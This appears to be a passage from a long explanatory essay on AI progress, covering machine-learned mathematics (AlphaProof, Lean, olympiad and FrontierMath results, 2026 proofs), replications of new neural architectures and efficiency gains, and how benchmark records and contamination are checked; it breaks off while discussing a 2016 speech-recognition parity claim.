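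If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from it. The method therefore needs a model that can already solve some of the problems after pretraining. During training with this method, R1-Zero, DeepSeek's first version, went from 15.6% to 71% on AIME. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

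The reward depends only on the final answer, so a bad argument that reaches the right number gets the same reward as a good one. Much of mathematics also has no short answer to check. A proof is right or wrong as a whole, and until recently only an expert could judge it.

### AlphaProof and Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so exactly that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. Contributors add definitions and proved results to a shared library, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that each addition makes later proofs easier to write.

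AlphaProof treats a proof in Lean as a game. The position is the list of statements it still has to prove, and a move is a command that replaces one of them with simpler ones. A network suggests moves, and a tree search like AlphaZero's explores them until nothing is left to prove. Lean rejects any invalid step, so the network can learn from a finished proof as a correct example.

Few problems had been written in Lean, so Google DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million ordinary problems into roughly 80 million formal statements. Bad translations did little harm because AlphaProof could still learn from trying to prove or disprove any precise statement.

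At the 2024 olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean. AlphaProof solved three, including one that only five contestants solved, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, and their combined score was one point short of gold. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, partly because it trained on variations of that problem, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

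Both routes replace human judges with automatic checks. Lean lets a system learn from statements whose truth nobody knows, but only in mathematics that someone can express in Lean. Answer checking is cruder but also works for programming and science questions, and the model it trains remains a general language model.

### Olympiad gold in 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested a language model on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit. Both solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Former medallists graded OpenAI's answers, and the olympiad's coordinators graded Google's.

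The result showed that training on checkable answers, combined with whatever the laboratories had added since, could produce arguments that experts accept. OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation while answering, and said it had not built the system for the olympiad. Google's system was somewhat less general because the company had given it a collection of good solutions and some hints on olympiad problems.

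Within days, the company Harmonic announced that its formal system Aristotle had also solved five of the six problems, with proofs in Lean.

### FrontierMath

The best models solved under 2% of FrontierMath when Epoch AI launched it in November 2024. A month later OpenAI announced about 25% for o3, but Epoch's own test of the released model did not match that figure. Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 48 problems, in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro solved six of them (13%) that autumn, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in early 2026, according to Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% that September.

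OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, so its models' scores could reflect contamination. However, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch kept back, the opposite of what leaked answers would produce. Memorizing all 28 would give a score of only 58%. Epoch revised Tier 4 after finding faults in two problems in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The early and late scores are therefore not strictly comparable, but faults in two problems can't explain a rise from 38% to 98%.

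The limits of existing models have also been a poor guide to what later models could do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* pooled every run of every model it had, found that together the models had solved 57% of the problems, and estimated that they would stay below 70% however many times they were run. That estimate may have been right about the models that existed then, but by September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

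### Open problems in 2026

AI was still unreliable at research mathematics in early 2026. In February OpenAI tried ten research-level problems, and its *First Proof submissions* (2026) rated at least five of the proofs as probably correct. OpenAI had been confident in another proof that turned out to be wrong.

In May an OpenAI model settled a question the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed about 80 years earlier. It asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed nobody could do better than a carefully spaced grid, but the model found a better arrangement. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the model as a language model trained for general reasoning. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade, with Lean proofs of all ten,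 according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).

The table gives the main autumn results and the state of each proof at the beginning of December.

| Result | Announced | State of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations: a fluid pushed by an outside force can "blow up" | 8 September, OpenAI | 166-page paper; checked in Lean |
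| 372 open problems in many fields | 6 October, OpenAI | 63% solved in full, 27% in special cases; Lean proofs for 42%; three withdrawn by 10 October |
| Euler equations, for fluids without friction: blow-up with no outside force | 20 November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu | Readable paper; checked in Lean |
| Navier–Stokes equations: blow-up with no outside force | 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster | Checked in Lean; paper still rough |
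| Riemann hypothesis and its generalized form | 20 November, Alpöge | Checked in Lean; readable account unfinished |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time, and its official wording allows an outside force. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 AI agents worked on OpenAI's proof. The company started after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems, and ran its model on all the open ones, according to a statement that Willison quotes. The agents took 88 hours. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who was working on a rival proof, published a statement on the resulting dispute over credit. In it, OpenAI staff describe their result as applying to the equations with an outside force. The November proof by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge,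 a mathematician at Anthropic, is stronger because it does not use that force.

The October release is unusual among announced milestones because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number at about 4,000, so the 372 were about 9% of the attempts, and the complete solutions about 6%. Most results each came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). The average result used about three hours of computation at the level of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's top subscription, according to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

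Some of these problems may have been easier than their reputations. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts and students spend less time on a problem once it is known to be hard, so an easy solution can go unnoticed. A search through thousands of problems will find such cases. This explanation is less plausible for the Riemann hypothesis, which people had been working on since 1859. It says that certain zeros of a function, the points where its value is zero, all lie on a single line, and it implies that prime numbers are spaced about as regularly as they could be. One of the October papers had already proved that no such zero lies beyond a fixed distance from the line, the first limit of its kind.

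Alpöge released the full proof as 17 million lines of Lean, because the version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later after four checks:

- the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis;
- the code compiles;
- the theorem it proves is exactly that statement;
- several independently written programs accept every step.

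*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that by 25 November a group at Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and that the shorter version passed the same kind of checks. Rubinstein's own 265-page guide still takes thirteen steps from the Lean code without explaining their proofs. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked this proof as the least well digested of the three November results. The proof has been shown to be correct but is not yet well understood.

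The Riemann proof is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone than the October results are. Alpöge says he chose the simplified setting in which two ideas could combine and steered the work to the right analogy, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a similar contrast between months of expert guidance and OpenAI's single prompts.

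The Riemann hypothesis result is strong evidence in another respect. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued, in a passage quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that with earlier results one could ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. The Riemann hypothesis, however, was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of advanced AI.

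### Which route was the better signal

AlphaProof came within a point of olympiad gold a year before any general model won gold, but the general models' gold was a better predictor of later progress. General language models found the unit-distance result and the November proofs. OpenAI credits its September and October results to one internal model, which it is also preparing to release for general scientific work. AlphaProof had no visible part in any of these results. In July 2024, an observer could reasonably have seen AlphaProof, like AlphaZero, as a powerful system for a field with exact rules. A general model that could write long, correct arguments in English was much less likely unless general models were about to get better at reasoning in every field.

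Other signs came before the gold medals. o1 appeared two months after AlphaProof's silver, and R1 followed four months later with a recipe that other laboratories copied. Together they showed that the training worked and was not one company's secret. The gold medals then showed that it carried over from short answers to proofs.

Formal proof complicates the comparison, because nearly all the famous results of autumn 2026 come with Lean proofs. Most of these results were discovered first and formalized in Lean afterward. OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes argument, and then GPT-6 Astra, a general model, spent 17 hours turning it into Lean. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours, assuming that a research page takes 20 times as much work as a textbook page. The assumption is rough, but even a tenth of that time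 would be far too much for most papers.

Specialized systems did some of this work earlier in the year. In March, Math, Inc. used its system Gauss to formalize a proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, according to a timeline published by Lean. By September, a general model could formalize a new and longer argument. AlphaProof's builders were therefore right that Lean would matter. The silver medal was a fair sign that machines would learn to write formal proofs at a high level, but a poor predictor of which kinds of systems would do so.

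OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published how they trained the models behind these proofs, and either company could have used Lean to check proofs automatically during training. If so, the general models build on AlphaProof's central idea, which deserves more credit than the public record supports.

Lean has also made announced results faster to confirm. Outsiders confirmed the Riemann proof in a day, whereas they needed months to reproduce most earlier AI milestones and never reproduced some. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observed that researchers now use a Lean proof as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they can explain it properly.

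### Gains outside mathematics

*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster calling the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison fits only if the recent gains are confined to mathematics, as Deep Blue's were to chess.

Progress in mathematics clearly came with progress in programming. In OpenAI's first tests, GPT-4o scored at the 11th percentile of human competitors on the contest site Codeforces, and o1 scored at the 89th. On a test of repairing real open-source software, o1 fixed 48.9% of the faults and o3 fixed 71.7%. A month after its gold at the mathematical olympiad, OpenAI entered general reasoning models in the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, without training any of them for it, and outscored all but five of the 330 human contestants. According to Todd, the best scores by the end of 2025 were 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard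 programming problems, and 40% on FrontierMath.

Gains in science were more uneven. On a set of graduate-level questions, o1 scored 78% and GPT-4o 56%. The gain was larger in subjects that involve more calculation, at 33 points in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. These are exam questions, and answering them correctly is very different from carrying out a successful experiment.

AI also improved at office work, though later. In 2025 OpenAI had professionals from 44 occupations compare AI work with a human expert's on tasks such as writing a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet. They rated GPT-5's work as good as or better than the expert's in 39% of cases, and GPT-5.2's in 71% that December. The tasks came with clear instructions and all the necessary files, which real work often lacks. OpenAI had also found that people preferred the first version of o1 to GPT-4o in mathematics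 and programming but not in personal writing, and o1's successors still had this weakness in the same period.

Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra show the same unevenness. ARC Prize found that it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. But *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, points out that in OpenAI's own tables the model that saturated Tier 4 came fourth on a broad index of abilities and last on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many subjects.

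AI therefore improved at mathematics along with programming, and was ahead of where it was in most other work. Part of the lead comes from how success is counted. An open problem needs only one correct proof, and Lean can identify it among any number of failed attempts, so a system that succeeds in 9% of its attempts can still produce a historic result. That success rate would be too low for office work. Results are more modest when researchers require reliability. According to Todd, in April 2026, a month before the unit-distance result, the best models had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours.

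Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, considers a world in which AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky expects the methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", and counts AI research as testable. The two views agree more than they seem to, since nobody has an automatic test for a good wedding. They differ on how much valuable work people can turn into a test, and the mathematics results don't show which view is right about that.

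## New architectures and their replications

Scaling worked for language models because developers already had an architecture that kept improving as they enlarged it. An architecture specifies the kinds of layers in a network, their order, and the calculation each layer does. Training sets the network's parameters, but researchers choose the architecture and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each training adjustment. Researchers usually announce a new architecture with a table of results in which it beats older ones.

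A new architecture's better score may have little to do with its design. The team may have tuned its own design more carefully than the older one, used better data or more compute, or had a lucky run, since scores vary with the random starting values. Tuning alone can produce a convincing gap between two equally good designs. Suppose 2% of the possible settings give either design a record score. A team that tries 100 settings for its own design has an 87% chance of a record (1 − 0.98^100). If it tries only five for the older design, it has a 10% chance of a record with that one.

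An ablation separates these causes by removing or swapping one component, keeping everything else the same, and measuring the change. Suppose a new network has a new memory and a new training schedule, and scores 80 where the old one scored 70. If it still scores 79 without the memory but only 71 with the old schedule, the schedule accounts for nearly all the gain, even if the network is named after its memory.

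### Older designs with equal tuning

In the mid-2010s most language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a design from 1997. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and maintains a running summary, using "gates" to control what it keeps and what it overwrites. Researchers kept publishing replacements with better scores. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the LSTM with two of them, the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design found by an automated search through thousands of candidates. The paper gave each design the same number of parameters and used an automatic tuner to choose its settings, which took about 1,500 trials for one LSTM.

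The table gives perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model's predictions of the next word are. A perplexity of 60 means the predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better.

| Design, about 25 million parameters | Earlier published result, Penn Treebank | After equal tuning, Penn Treebank | After equal tuning, Wikitext-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
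| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM, the oldest of the three designs, went from last to first in the replication by Melis and colleagues. They estimated that random variation could explain differences of up to about 1.0, so its lead over NAS on Penn Treebank is small but real. Tuning mattered more than the choice of design. Choosing settings for Wikitext-2 instead of Penn Treebank lowered a smaller LSTM's perplexity on Wikitext-2 from 83.2 to 69.1. On a third dataset the three designs were nearly level. The researchers couldn't rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the inventors of the newer designs had already tuned them well.

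Generative adversarial networks (GANs) had a similar problem. A GAN consists of two competing networks, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) tested seven versions on four image datasets. They used the same network for nearly all of them, tried 100 random settings for each, and retrained with the best setting 50 times. Reproducing the work would take almost seven years on a single graphics processor.

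No version of the GAN scored best on every dataset, and a "bad" version could beat a "good" one if it was given enough extra tuning. Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any version consistently outperformed the original from 2014, although the 2017 Wasserstein GAN had a better average score than the original on all four datasets, and a clearly better one on two. They also used only one modest network, and larger ones might have shown bigger differences. *StudioGAN* (2022) later put 30 GANs into one software library and listed practices that had made earlier comparisons unfair.

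### The Transformer

These results gave good reason to distrust new designs. Melis and colleagues published theirs in July 2017, a month after the Transformer paper, but had not tested the Transformer. An observer who distrusted the Transformer because of their results would have underestimated the design behind most later large language models.

The Transformer removed the LSTM's running summary. An LSTM can't process the hundredth word until it has finished the ninety-ninth, so extra chips do little to speed up its training on a passage. A Transformer lets every token look directly at the others through a calculation called attention:

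1. Each token produces three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value.
2. The network multiplies one token's query by another token's key, item by item, and adds up the results to get a score.
3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.
4. The token's output is the average of all the values, using these weights.

In "The trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", the query for "it" might give scores of 2 for "trophy", 1 for "case" and 0 for "fit". Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. If the other words are ignored, dividing each result by the total gives weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, so the output draws mostly on "trophy". Training teaches the network which queries and keys to produce. The scores for all the words can be computed at the same time, which suits graphics processors.

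In tests by Vaswani and colleagues, the Transformer scored a record 28.4 on English-to-German translation, on a scale that measures overlap with human translations, and it trained much faster than its rivals. One reviewer for NIPS 2017, the conference that accepted the paper, called the approach "quite strikingly different" and noted, before mentioning the score, that it removed a serial bottleneck in training. Removing that bottleneck turned out to matter more than the score because it allowed developers to use far more compute.

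### Changes to the Transformer

Hundreds of papers then proposed improvements to the Transformer, and most models used few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 of these changes in one codebase at Google. They trained each version on the same web text with almost the same settings, then tested it on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation. The standard model had about 223 million parameters.

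Most of the changes didn't help. Most of those that did were small, added parameters or computation, or came from the same codebase. The researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the reimplementations, and all six who replied confirmed that they were correct. The researchers also tried 25 more configurations of the Universal Transformer, one of the changes that hadn't helped. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the standard Transformer's 2.182.

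The study was a good forecast of what developers would adopt. The modifications that did well in it included SwiGLU, a small change to the calculation inside each layer, and RMS normalization, a simpler way to keep the numbers passing between layers in a steady range. Both are now standard. Mixture-of-experts layers also did well, and many leading models use them.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer changes and a model of 1.2 billion parameters. Because a few of that many changes can appear to help by luck, they measured how much the standard model's score varied between runs and set a stricter threshold. Six changes looked like improvements, but only two met the threshold. At 3 billion parameters, training with one of the two broke down in every attempt. The other, Softpick, had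 raised average accuracy by 0.9 percentage points at 1.2 billion.

Zhao and colleagues also found that a bad design can still score well on loss, the usual measure in such comparisons. Replacing one step of attention with a different function made the loss only 2.4% worse, but cut average accuracy on 12 tests by 16 points. They used the same training recipe for every design, so a design that needs its own recipe would have done badly. They also left out designs that replace the Transformer.

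### Tracing the gains in efficiency

If most changes do so little, it is puzzling that language models now need so much less compute to train. One estimate, based on hundreds of published models, is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular inventions, measuring each by how much compute it saves. If an old method needs compute C to reach some loss and a new one needs C ÷ f, the gain is f.

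They first ran ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tuning the learning rate for each version and measuring the compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each layer's calculation, instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| "Rotary" encoding of word order, instead of the 2017 version | 1.44 |
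| SwiGLU, instead of the earlier GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMS normalization, instead of standard layer normalization | 1.09 |
| A different schedule for the size of adjustments | under 1.05 |

The gains from individual changes don't multiply when the changes are combined. Four of the changes separate the researchers' "modern" Transformer from a "retro" one resembling the 2017 design. Their separate gains multiply to 3.55, but making all four changes together gave a gain of only 1.33 according to curves fitted to many runs, or 2.7 according to single runs. The researchers compare the separate tests to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car. The car would probably run worse than a real Model T because the parts don't fit together, so the test would exaggerate the value of a modern engine. Even the whole step from an LSTM to a modern Transformer gave a gain of only 7.9 at this scale.

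Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM grew with compute, from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a loss of 4.4, and the curves imply a gain of about 77 at 2017 compute levels. The retro and modern Transformers improved at nearly the same rate, and both differed greatly from the LSTM.

### Two designs that separate with scale

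The fitted curves show how a comparison at one size can mislead. After subtracting 1.9, the estimated loss that no model can avoid, the researchers' formulas are

Transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067

The LSTM has the smaller starting number, which helps it at low compute, but its loss falls more slowly. Adding the 1.9 back gives these losses:

| Compute (operations) | Transformer | LSTM | Gain from using the Transformer |
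|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 7.23 | 7.24 | 1 |
| 10^16 | 4.70 | 5.26 | 7 |
| 10^19 | 3.37 | 4.02 | 49 |
| 10^22 | 2.68 | 3.23 | about 340 |

The Transformer and the LSTM tie at 10^13 operations, so a comparison at that scale would give no reason to switch. At 10^19 operations the LSTM's loss is 4.02. According to its fitted formula, the Transformer reaches the same loss with about 2 × 10^17 operations, which is 49 times less compute. The gap in loss hardly changes over the last three rows, but the compute saving keeps growing because each further cut in loss takes far more compute than the one before. The formulas were fitted only to runs above 10^16 operations, so the first row and the last two are extrapolations.

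### How much the reconstruction explains

Extending the curves to the compute of 2023, about 10^22 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of about 3,360:

- The change from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352.
- Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the balance between model size and text contributed 3.7.
- Everything else contributed 2.6.

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where equal multiplications count equally. The result is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 the researchers set out to explain. They suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens or many small unmeasured improvements could account for the difference.

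The total is very uncertain. When the researchers made the difference in slope between the two designs 25% larger or smaller, keeping the loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because it learned from errors over only 32 tokens at a time, compared with 128 for the Transformer, and because few researchers have looked for the best way to scale LSTMs. The two main changes still accounted for most of the gain in every variation.

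Data may explain much of the rest. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) describes an experiment that combined model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The scores came from ten fairly easy tests, and cleaner data may help small models more than large ones. The article warns against dismissing the design work, because many changes mattered mainly by keeping very large training runs from failing. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also suspects that better data and a few scale-dependent changes account for most of the measured gains.

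When a gain depends on scale, the apparent speed of progress depends on which architecture is used for comparison. Ever larger Transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design appear to become 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs. They show no progress relative to ordinary Transformers if Gundlach and colleagues are right that their advantage of about twofold doesn't grow with scale.

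### Designs that made news

DeepMind's **Neural Turing Machine**, a 2014 network with a separate memory, learned simple procedures such as copying and sorting from examples. A successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer, appeared in *Nature* in 2016 and could answer questions about family trees and plan routes on the London Underground. In 2018 Mark Collier and Joeran Beel reported that open-source versions of the Neural Turing Machine were unstable in training or fell short of the published results. As far as anyone outside the laboratories can tell, the leading systems of 2026 don't use either design. They do use attention, which is nearly the same calculation as the Neural Turing Machine's reading step, where the network compared a query with every row of memory and took a weighted average. But the Transformer took attention mainly from research on translation.

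**GANs** were the leading method of making realistic images, especially faces, for several years. In May 2021 OpenAI researchers showed that diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, could do better. Most well-known image generators since then have used diffusion or predicted images token by token. Adversarial training is still used for some components. Stable Diffusion, for example, compresses images with a network that was trained partly against a discriminator. GANs were an important advance in image generation, but they contributed almost nothing to general language models.

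**Capsule networks.** Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google introduced a working version in October 2017, and it drew press attention partly because of Hinton's role in AlexNet. Ordinary image networks detect parts well, such as an eye or a nose, but keep little information about how the parts fit together. Capsules recorded each part's position and angle, and a process called routing sent this information to the larger object that the parts agreed on. The design did very well on handwritten digits, but its error rate on small colour photographs was far from the best. Routing was the distinctive feature of capsules, but when a team compared five routing methods in 2019 with connecting everything equally or at random, the simpler versions often did better. Leading systems dropped the design.

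Researchers led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced **Kolmogorov–Arnold networks** in April 2024. Each connection in these networks applies its own adjustable curve to its input, whereas a connection in an ordinary network multiplies its input by one number. The announcement reported better accuracy with fewer parameters on small mathematical and scientific problems, and the idea spread quickly online. Three months later a team at the National University of Singapore compared the two types with equal parameters or computation. Ordinary networks did better on images, text and audio, and did worse only on fitting formulas. An ordinary network given the same kind of curve matched or beat the new design on formulas too. No leading general system is known to use Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, though some scientists use them for small problems.

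**Mamba.** Albert Gu and Tri Dao released Mamba in December 2023 as an alternative to attention. A Transformer compares each token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Mamba instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, as the older LSTM does, but graphics processors can compute it in parallel during training. In June 2024 NVIDIA researchers trained versions with 8 billion parameters. Mamba matched Transformers on standard tests but was worse at copying details from earlier in a text, which a fixed-size summary can lose. Adding a few attention layers fixed the problem, and this hybrid beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tests. IBM and NVIDIA have since released hybrid language models, but most leading general systems are still Transformers.

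### Mixture of experts

Mixture-of-experts layers got far less attention than capsules or GANs. The idea dates from 1991, and Google researchers revived it for language in January 2017, five months before the Transformer paper. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them, so a developer can add parameters without adding much computation per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token. Google has said its Gemini models use the design too.

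Evidence in favour of mixture-of-experts was public by 2021. In experiments by Narang and colleagues, a mixture-of-experts version of the Transformer had nearly three times as many parameters as the standard one, did about 5% more computation, and reached a final loss of 1.785 instead of 1.838. That small comparison understated the benefit, which grows with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies that found this growth, one estimating a gain of a factor of 7 at 10^22 operations and the other a factor of 20 at 10^20. Both estimates are well above the factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assumed, so there are probably at least three scale-dependent improvements.

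### Telling the cases apart at the time

An observer could have told several of these cases apart fairly soon after the announcements by looking for independent comparisons.

| Design | First announced | Informative comparison | Delay | Its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Turing Machine | October 2014 | Attempts to reproduce it, 2018 | About 4 years | Unreliable |
| GANs | June 2014 | Contest with diffusion models, 2021 | 7 years | Overtaken |
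| Mixture of experts | January 2017 | Narang and colleagues, 2021 | 4 years | Helps |
| Transformer | June 2017 | Comparison with LSTMs by Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 2½ years | Better, especially on longer text |
| Capsule networks | October 2017 | Ablation of routing, 2019 | Under 2 years | Central feature often unhelpful |
| Mamba | December 2023 | NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter test, 2024 | 6 months | Best when combined with attention |
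| Kolmogorov–Arnold networks | April 2024 | Comparison with equal parameters, 2024 | 3 months | Helps only with formulas |

Tuning the baseline as carefully as the new architecture and running ablations are good ways to find reported gains that don't hold up, and researchers now do both more quickly. These methods are worse at identifying successes, because even the Transformer looks like a modest improvement at best in a small comparison. Identifying a success requires training both designs at several sizes and comparing how quickly the loss falls as size increases.

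That test was feasible in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics processors of a type that went on sale that year, and Vaswani and colleagues had trained the first Transformers on the same number. But few people had a reason to try it, because a large study of scaling curves in 2017 had found that changing the design made little difference to the slope. Careful readers would have expected the two lines to stay parallel. By 2021, speech researchers had found that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs.

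The test also has limits. GANs would have passed many comparisons in 2014, but their results could not have shown that a different method would overtake them seven years later. A steep curve also helps little if the hardware can't run the design efficiently, which was one of the problems with capsules.

Scale-dependent designs are also getting harder for outsiders to find. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that do worse than existing ones in small experiments but better in large ones. A university group would normally discard such a design after its first test. Only a few companies can afford to test it at the scale where it would do better, and they publish little about the designs they use. Forethought argues that growing compute makes such designs easier to notice because their advantage becomes so large. For example, even a badly built Transformer in 2026 would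 easily beat an LSTM. But this applies only to the companies with the compute, since outsiders would see a better model and not the design behind it.

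## Benchmark records

Laboratories announce most new designs and models with a record score on a benchmark. Whether the system would do about as well on fresh questions of the same kind is a separate matter from whether its score predicted performance on other tasks, and a score can pass one of these checks and fail the other. Image classifiers did worse on new photographs than on the benchmark's original ones, but those that scored higher on the original photographs also scored higher on the new ones. The reading systems of 2018 did as well on new questions about Wikipedia articles as on the old ones, but much worse on questions about product reviews.

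### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

By 2019 researchers had been testing image classifiers on the same photographs for most of a decade, which can make progress look greater than it is even if nobody cheats. A team that tries many designs and publishes the one with the best test score has partly selected for luck with those photographs. After thousands of teams have done this, nobody knows how much of the rise in scores is due to luck.

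In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested 67 existing classifiers on 10,000 new images. They collected the photographs from Flickr, a source of the originals, and paid online workers to check the labels, much as Fei-Fei Li's team had done for ImageNet. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower than on the original test set. When they repeated the exercise for CIFAR-10, a smaller test with ten categories of tiny pictures, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

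The newest networks lost slightly less accuracy on the new tests than older ones did. If luck had produced the records, they should have lost the most, because they came from the most selection. Counting only each network's first guess, AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and that of one of the best networks of 2018 fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so the newer network's lead grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. Across all the networks, each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new test for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10.

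The drop probably came mostly from the choice of photographs. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones by how many workers agreed with the label, estimated from a few workers per image. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed that this method lets in harder images than intended, because some unclear pictures get high agreement by chance. After correcting for the error, they estimated a drop of about 3.6 points instead of 11.7. The ImageNet records were therefore slightly too high, but they were still a reliable measure of progress.

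### Contamination

Language models have a worse problem, because their training text comes from the web, where people post test questions and answers. Suppose a model has memorized a share c of a test's answers and would get a share a of the others right. Its score is then

c + (1 − c) × a

Memorizing 20% of the answers raises a score of 50% to 60%, but a score of 95% only to 96%. Contamination therefore inflates the scores of weak models most, and can make these models look closer to the leaders than they are.

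*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models scored higher on GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, because they had seen its problems in training. The researchers' company, Scale AI, had people write about 1,200 new problems without help from language models. These matched the old ones in the number of steps, the size of the answers and how many of them people could solve. Some families of models did worse on the new problems at almost every model size. The largest drop was 13 points in the first version of the paper and 8 in a later one. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact wording of the old problems tended to drop more, as would be expected if they had seen them in training. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Scale AI kept the new problems private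 to keep them out of training data.

### Claims of human parity

A claim that a machine has matched human performance requires accurate scores for both the machine and people. In the three best-known claims from 2016 to 2018, the human score was the less reliable of the two.

**Speech.** In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its system transcribed recorded telephone calls as accurately as professional transcribers. The measure was word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. On Switchboard, a collection of calls between strangers, the system and the transcribers both had an error rate of 5.9%. On CallHome, a collection of calls mostly between friends and family, the system's error rate was 11.1% and the transcribers' was 11.3%.

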